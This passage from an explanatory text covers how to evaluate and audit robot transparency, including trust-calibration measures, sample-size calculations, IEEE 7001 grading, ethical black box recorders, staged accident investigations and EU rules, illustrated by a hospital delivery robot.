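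People who use the corridor should decide beforehand in which situations the robot's behaviour ought to change, because a designer who decides afterwards may be tempted to call every change correct. They should also judge whether the new behaviour is right, since a robot could move away from the lifts and then wait in front of a fire exit.

The wording of the correction matters too. In the dialogue system for the shop robot, "you can't" and "you can not" had opposite effects. Someone who knew the system would avoid this problem without thinking, so the evaluator should give participants a goal, such as getting the robot away from the lifts, and let them use their own words or gestures. The evaluator should measure how many people succeed, how many give up and how long it takes, because for a bystander like Ackerman, a correction that works after 30 seconds is a failure.

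Finally, the evaluator checks whether the robot still follows the correction the next day, after a restart, and after someone else gives it an instruction. If the robot is supposed to forget a bystander's request once the encounter ends, the evaluator also needs to confirm that it does.

### Trust that follows the robot's abilities

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) traces research on calibrated trust to industrial automation, where operators had to decide when to rely on their machines. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. If the hospital robot often goes to the wrong room, a clear account of its limits should make people trust it less.

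Pagliarani and colleagues borrow two further ideas from Lee and See's work on automation. Resolution is how much trust changes with ability. Someone who trusts a robot equally whether it grasps 60 or 90 per cent of objects has poor resolution. Specificity means trusting the robot for the right function at the right time, and it is poor if someone assumes a robot will hand things over safely because it grasps well.

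The total amount of reliance doesn't show whether trust is calibrated. Suppose the hospital robot tells staff which corridor is clear, and is right 75 per cent of the time:

| Ward | Right advice that staff follow | Wrong advice that staff follow | All advice that staff follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| B | 95% | 15% | 75% |

Staff on two wards could follow a robot's advice equally often even if only one group could tell when it was wrong. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* notes that researchers have linked the number of times people follow a system's predictions to both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. That count would be the same for both wards. The usual experiment is more informative because it changes how trustworthy the system is and can show whether people's reliance changes in response.

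Bystanders don't rely on a robot in this way, so they need a different measure. The evaluator can ask them how close they think the robot would come before stopping, then compare their answers with the real distance. Pagliarani and colleagues want overestimates and underestimates reported separately. If the robot stops at two metres, and half the bystanders expect one metre and half expect three, the average error is zero even though everyone is wrong. The evaluator can also count how often people unnecessarily step back from the robot or avoid it.

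Many studies depend on ratings instead. The review *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025) found that 26.5 per cent of studies used questions written for the application and 20.6 per cent used validated questionnaires. Another 23.5 per cent combined measures, such as questionnaires and observed behaviour. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues that a single overall rating can't capture trust calibration, which depends on the robot's ability and changes over time.

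People's actions can even contradict what they say. Pagliarani and colleagues cite an experiment in which people obeyed irreversible and privacy-sensitive requests from a visibly faulty home robot, although they rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy. A questionnaire alone would have suggested that they were suitably wary. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) interprets its two trust questionnaires together with behavioural measures, partly because people fill in the questionnaires after the event.

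A study from Eindhoven University of Technology shows that a good rating may reveal little about a robot's transparency. In *Here's Looking at You, Robot* (2023), people in a laboratory debated the footbridge dilemma with a robot, discussing whether to push a man off a bridge to save five others. When a screen showed extra information as transparency cues, people rated the robot as significantly more competent, but not as warmer or as having more of a mind.

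Ratings of warmth and mind changed between the start and end of the debate. Changes in how people saw the robot's mind and social qualities correlated with trust, but the cues didn't. People described the robot as logical, unemotional and intentional, and their descriptions focused on its gaze and speech. The paper suggests that cues may be of little use in an important decision if people don't notice them.

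The competence rating might therefore reflect how the screen made the robot look rather than what people learned from it. The reported results don't settle this, because they don't show whether people with the cues could better predict the robot's position on a new dilemma. A repeat of the experiment could include that test and ask participants what the screen displayed. Even a perfect score wouldn't mean that people should trust the robot more. Wortham and Theodorou (2017), in *Robot transparency, trust and utility*, had already concluded from the literature that transparency has complex effects on trust, particularly outside industry.

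Ratings are still useful, because a robot that people dislike or fear may be a bad choice for a ward even if everyone understands it. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) presents TOROS, a 26-item questionnaire developed in English, German and Italian with 1,223 participants. It covers how illegible, explainable and predictable a robot seems, and gives researchers a common way to compare impressions. But an item such as "The robot's behavior is predictable" measures whether people think they can predict the robot. Evaluators can check whether people are right by using a prediction test alongside the questionnaire.

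### How good is good enough?

The evaluator should set the pass marks before collecting any data, and they should depend on the harm a failure would cause. For the hospital robot, they might be:

| Test | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|
| Understanding | 70% of visitors predict its next move, and clearly more than without its signals |
| Fidelity | It does what it said in at least 19 of 20 recreated situations |
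| Correction | It makes at least 90% of needed changes and at most 5% of unwanted ones, none of them dangerous |
| Trust | Staff follow at least 90% of its right advice and at most 20% of its wrong advice |

These numbers are only examples, and a hospital might reasonably choose stricter ones. It shouldn't combine the measures into one score, because the robot's popularity with staff would then offset false explanations.

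The number of participants depends on the size of the difference the evaluator wants to detect. Suppose 50 per cent of visitors can predict the robot's next move without a signal, and the designer hopes that a new signal will raise this to 70 per cent. One group sees the signal, another doesn't, and each person answers one question. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

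`n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²`

Here p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.7, and p is their average, 0.6. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, which is the chance of finding a difference when there isn't one. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The calculation is:

`n = [1.96 × 0.693 + 0.84 × 0.678]² / 0.04 ≈ 93`

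The evaluator therefore needs about 93 people in each group, or 186 in all. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 60 to 70 per cent, would take about 356 people in each group. With only 15 in each, the smallest improvement the study could reliably detect would be from 50 to about 95 per cent.

Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion to the number of questions, because someone who gets one answer right is more likely to get the next one right too. If each person answers six questions and the correlation between each person's answers is 0.3, the evaluator needs 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 times as many answers as if the answers were independent. That is about 233 answers per group, which takes 39 people instead of 16.

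Studies that test people again later also have to allow for dropouts. Only 30 of Narayan's 39 participants came back for a second test 24 to 36 hours after the first. At that dropout rate, an evaluator who wants to finish with 93 people in a group has to start with 121. Narayan's groups had 12 to 14 people in the first test and 8 to 12 in the second. Each person answered several questions, but groups this small could still miss a useful improvement. The two groups that had to explain their answers improved slightly between the tests while the third got worse, but differences that small could easily be chance.

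Rare but dangerous misunderstandings require a different sample-size calculation. Suppose the hospital wants to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one visitor in a hundred will step in front of the robot because they wrongly expect it to stop. It would have to test about 300 visitors without seeing this happen once. A laboratory can seldom recruit that many people for one robot, so the hospital will probably have to keep counting these incidents after the robot starts work.

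## Keeping records and meeting transparency standards

The hospital needs records to keep counting those incidents, and so does anyone who has to work out why one happened. A visitor who stepped in front of the robot may remember where it was, but can't know what it had detected, which norms it was following or who had last changed them. An outside assessor can check whether the robot has features that would let people find this out before approving it, but after an accident the assessor depends on what the robot recorded.

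### How IEEE 7001 grades a robot

The IEEE 7001-2021 standard sets out how to grade those features. IEEE published it on 4 March 2022 and lists it as active (IEEE, 2022). Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory chaired the group that wrote it. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the draft, under which information counts towards transparency only if it is honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form the recipient can understand.

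The draft has a scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups of people. In shortened form, these are some of the things it asks of a robot:

| Group | Lower levels | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances (1), or an interactive version (2) | A "why did you just do that?" function (3), a "what would you do if...?" function (4) |
| Public and bystanders | The robot identifies itself as an autonomous system (1) | Information about the data it collects (2) |
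| Safety certifiers | A description of the system and how the maker validated it (2) | A simulation of the robot (3), and further up, source code and test materials |
| Accident investigators | A recording they can play back (1), a time-stamped log of sensors, commands and movements (2) | Decisions, in a standard format (3), the reasons for them (4), tools for visualising the log (5) |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Certified quality management (1), an ethical risk assessment (2) | Processes of ethical governance (3), complete audit trails (4) |

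For each level, the assessor checks whether the robot demonstrably has the required feature. The robot gets a separate grade for each group, and it complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one of them, so Winfield and colleagues consider it misleading to say only that a robot "complies". They recommend choosing the levels a robot needs by assessing the harm it could do. A company can also use the scale to write a specification before building the robot.

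The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also has everything in levels 1 to 3, but a designer may skip one of the levels for users.

### Grading a hospital delivery robot

Suppose the hospital's delivery robot comes with a manual that explains its doorway rule and how long a delay it will accept. It introduces itself as a robot when it meets people. It also stores video and a time-stamped log of its sensor readings, commands and wheel movements, in the maker's own format. An assessor might grade it like this:

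| Group | Level | Evidence | Cheapest change that would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 | The manual | A button that makes it explain its last action (level 3) |
| Bystanders | 1 | The spoken introduction | Labels on its cameras and microphones, and a public notice about what it stores (level 2) |
| Investigators | 2 | The video and the log | Logging its decisions as well, in a published format (level 3) |

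The button is cheap only if the robot's planner, like the shop robot's, already compares alternatives by the norms they break. If the planner is a trained model, the maker would first have to check whether its explanations were true, and an interactive manual (level 2) would probably cost less.

The labels would cost almost nothing, but they would show a visitor only where the cameras are, not where the robot is going. This is the weakest part of the scale for anyone in Ackerman's position. Even while it stood on the ramp, the Starship robot could have earned level 1 for bystanders with a recorded greeting, and level 2 with a sticker and a web page.

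The hospital should ask for more than level 3 for investigators. The 2021 paper specifies an invented hospital vacuum cleaner, whose maker decides not to log the reasons for the robot's decisions because it has few behaviours and doesn't learn. That argument doesn't apply to a robot that weighs blocked doorways against late deliveries, because it can stop in the same doorway on two days for different reasons. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, investigators could tell from the data recorded in driverless cars what went wrong but not why.

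An assessor who checks only that a feature exists could also pass a robot whose button plays invented reasons. The honesty requirement forbids this, but detecting it requires recreating the situation the robot described. The grades can also go out of date. If the hospital changes the ranking of the norms a month after approval, the manual may be wrong from that day. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) argues that certification needs to continue while such systems are running. For this robot, that would mean repeating the relevant checks after each change.

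### The ethical black box

The draft of IEEE 7001 gives little detail about what a robot's recorder must do. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) supply the details in a draft open standard for the robot equivalent of a flight data recorder. They call the recorder "ethical" because they think it would be irresponsible to put a robot among people without one.

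The recorder collects what the robot senses, what it tells its motors to do, what they actually do, and what it decides. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so recording can't affect the robot's behaviour. By default, the recorder stores movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, and it might store a camera image every ten. It stores commands when people give them. Once the memory is full, each new record overwrites the oldest.

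The draft is a request for comments, and it has gaps. For records of what the robot does, it requires only housekeeping entries such as the time and a checksum, so a recorder could follow the format and store nothing useful. An optional field holds the robot's decision and the reason for it, such as "obstacle detected", but makers who use the field can leave out the reason, and each maker chooses its own decision codes.

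There is no field for norms. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, had already argued that a recorder should store the internal states of a robot's ethical governor, the component that checks its actions against ethical rules. For a planner that works from ranked norms, the record would need at least these entries:

| Entry | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|
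| Norms in force | "Don't block doorways", "don't be late" |
| Their ranking | Equal priority; a blocked doorway weighs 5, a minute's delay weighs 1 |
| Who changed them and when | The logistics manager lowered the doorway weight from 10 to 5 on 3 March |
| What the planner believed | The only other place to stop would mean a delay of 8 minutes |
| Alternatives it rejected, with their scores | Waiting in the alcove: 8. Blocking the doorway: 5 |

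A builder could put these into the draft's format without waiting for a new version, because it lets makers define fields of their own.

Suppose the robot blocked a doorway on 10 March and a porter with a trolley ran into it. The investigator has the record above, and the lift's log shows that the delay would actually have been 2 minutes. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) recommends why-because analysis, in which investigators draw a graph of events and test each link by asking whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one. With the old weight of 10, the robot would have waited, because 10 is more than 8. With the right estimate, it would have waited even at the new weight, because 5 is more than 2. The manager's change and the bad estimate were therefore both causes. An ordinary log would have shown the robot rolling into the doorway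 and stopping, but not the weight or the estimate that led it to do so.

The graph also includes things that should have happened and didn't, which Winfield and colleagues call "unevents". A log of actions shows these poorly. The most important fact about the robot on Forbes Avenue was that it didn't move, so a useful recorder would have had to store each decision to keep waiting and whatever the robot knew about the person in the road.

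The robot should keep its record of norms in a separate memory and never overwrite it. An aircraft's flight recorder keeps 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds, which is usually enough to reconstruct a crash. But the manager changed the weight a week before the porter's accident, and a recorder that overwrites its oldest data could have lost that change by then. At the size of the image in the draft's example, one picture every ten seconds comes to about 2.7 gigabytes a day. Years of changes to a list of norms would fit in a fraction of that.

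Investigators also need to know that nobody has altered the record. The draft's checksum would reveal accidental damage, but it isn't cryptographic, so someone who edited a record could calculate a new one. A digital signature would make it much harder to hide an edit. It would also help if someone other than the robot's maker kept a copy, since in Pittsburgh the only footage belonged to Starship.

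### Staged accidents

Winfield's team has tested the recorder in mock investigations as part of a project called RoboTIPS. Volunteers play the victim and the witnesses. Other volunteers, who don't know the script, then interview them, examine the robot's log and try to work out what happened.

The RoboTIPS project has staged three mock accident investigations. In July 2022, five volunteers acted out an accident with Pepper, a humanoid robot, playing a care robot. RoboTIPS reports that the two investigators correctly worked out what part the robot had played. The June 2023 case involved a girl who had become attached to a robot dog before a software virus changed its behaviour. The team staged only the investigation, since acting out psychological harm to a child would have been unethical, and the investigators again found the cause.

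The third case is the most informative because part of the recording failed. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a warehouse worker, "Paul", who wears a powered frame that helps him lift boxes. He gets into a scuffle with a colleague, "Mike", who falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the frame's strength to push him, which Paul denies. Paul then goes back to work alone, against his manager's advice, and a box falls on his face. He says the frame stopped responding, but the manager thinks he was upset and made a wrong movement.

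The frame's recorder was supposed to store twelve values every second, six of them from the sensors that read Paul's muscles and from the decisions based on those readings. On the day, a fault that nobody had planned meant that the muscle readings were missing. This is what the investigators could establish:

| Question | What the log showed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | No arm movement by the frame during the scuffle, but no muscle readings | Perhaps not, with low confidence |
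| Why did the box fall? | Every value dropped to zero | The frame lost power, with high confidence |

Without the log, Paul might well have taken the blame for the second accident, since he had ignored advice and his manager had a plausible story about his nerves. The zeros in the log could in principle also have come from a broken recorder, but Paul's account and the paramedic's difficulty moving Paul's arm both fit a loss of power. The investigators recommended a fail-safe so the frame can't freeze under a load, and an alarm for when the muscle sensors fail.

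These exercises show that outsiders can use such a log to settle a question witnesses disagree about, and that one missing group of sensors can leave another question unanswered. They are weaker evidence of how much the recorder adds, because its designers organised all three and report no comparison with investigators who used only interviews. In the exoskeleton case, two people investigated on a single day, while a real inquiry would take a larger team weeks or months. None of the reported causes was a choice between norms, so nobody has yet shown that investigators can understand a record of weights and rejected alternatives. A staged accident in a hospital doorway would be a good test of this.

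### What European law asks for

IEEE 7001 is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding. UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, from a project by people who wrote the standard, proposes that the law should at least require a recorder in every robot.

The EU's AI Act requires less than that of most robots. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure that people who deal directly with an AI system know that it is one, unless this is obvious. This is close to level 1 for bystanders in IEEE 7001. Stricter rules, which don't apply yet, will require systems the Act classes as high-risk to log events automatically and come with instructions that let the organisation using them interpret their output. A delivery robot isn't automatically high-risk, and even when the rules do cover one, the instructions will go to the hospital, not to its visitors. The Act also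 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision, but only if certain high-risk systems contributed to it and it has legal or similarly serious effects, so a robot's decision to wait in a doorway would hardly qualify.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, comes closer to requiring robots to disclose their plans. A machine that has some autonomy and whose behaviour can evolve must communicate its planned actions, including what it is going to do and why, in a way that operators can understand. Operators are the people who run, clean, move or repair the machine. A porter who loads the robot would probably count as one, but a visitor walking past it wouldn't.

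The regulation also requires makers to enable two kinds of record for software that performs a safety function: data about safety-related decisions, kept for a year, and a log of new software versions, kept for five years. These records are meant to show a national authority that the machine complies with the rules. If the doorway norm is part of the delivery planner rather than the safety software, the records might not have to include the manager's change on 3 March.

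Both laws therefore require information about the robot, but neither gives bystanders access to the robot's norms, their ranking or the alternatives it rejected. A hospital that wants its visitors to have this information would have to ask for it in its contract with the maker.

### Privacy, secrecy and people who exploit the rules

A recorder good enough to explain an accident will also record people who were not involved in one. The draft standard has fields for camera images and sound, so a hospital robot would record patients. Explanations can also leak information. Winfield and colleagues' 2021 paper gives the example of a robot toy whose answers reveal something about the child who owns it.

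The paper's hospital vacuum cleaner avoids the problem by logging no personal data. A delivery robot could partly do the same by storing "person, 0.8 metres ahead, not moving" instead of a picture. In Pittsburgh, a series of these entries might have settled whether Ackerman had to stop, without showing her face, but it probably wouldn't have shown her wheelchair jolting up the kerb. A reasonable compromise is to overwrite images within a day unless somebody reports an incident, and to let the person who reports it see the images of themselves. The record of norms can last much longer because it contains no information about patients, though it names the staff who changed the norms.

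Those staff may worry about blame. In aviation, investigators may use the information they collect only to improve safety, not to punish people or support legal claims, so that people will speak openly. IEEE 7001, by contrast, includes lawyers among the five groups meant to benefit from transparency. If the hospital disciplined the manager for lowering the doorway weight, other managers might avoid making changes the wards needed, or make them under a colleague's login. But the porter with the injured hand has a fair claim to know why the robot was there. The hospital could give the robot's record to the porter and the court, and keep what staff say in safety interviews out of disciplinary hearings.

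Protecting trade secrets is a fair reason for companies not to publish source code, and the standard doesn't ask them to. Only the higher levels for safety certifiers may involve code, and a certifier can sign a confidentiality agreement. Trade secrets are a much weaker reason to withhold norms and their ranking. Knowing that a robot "will block a doorway to avoid a delay of more than five minutes" doesn't help a competitor build a planner. Disclosing this may embarrass the company, but people who use the doorway have a good reason to want to know it.

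Security is a harder problem, because a published rule can help someone who wants to exploit it. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy is often a system's first line of defence. If the hospital publishes that the robot stops for anyone who stands in front of it, a thief learns how to stop a trolley full of medicines. But hiding the rule wouldn't protect the medicines for long, because the thief could discover it by standing in front of the robot once. A locked compartment would protect them better. The hospital can publish how the robot treats people and keep the lock codes, alarm settings and times of valuable deliveries secret.

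Makers can exploit published rules too, by adding whatever raises a grade with the least effort. A few labels could raise the delivery robot from level 1 to level 2 for bystanders, and its maker could advertise the improvement even if visitors understood its movements no better. A hospital can guard against this by specifying in the contract the level it wants for each group, and by tying part of the payment to whether visitors can predict where the robot will go.
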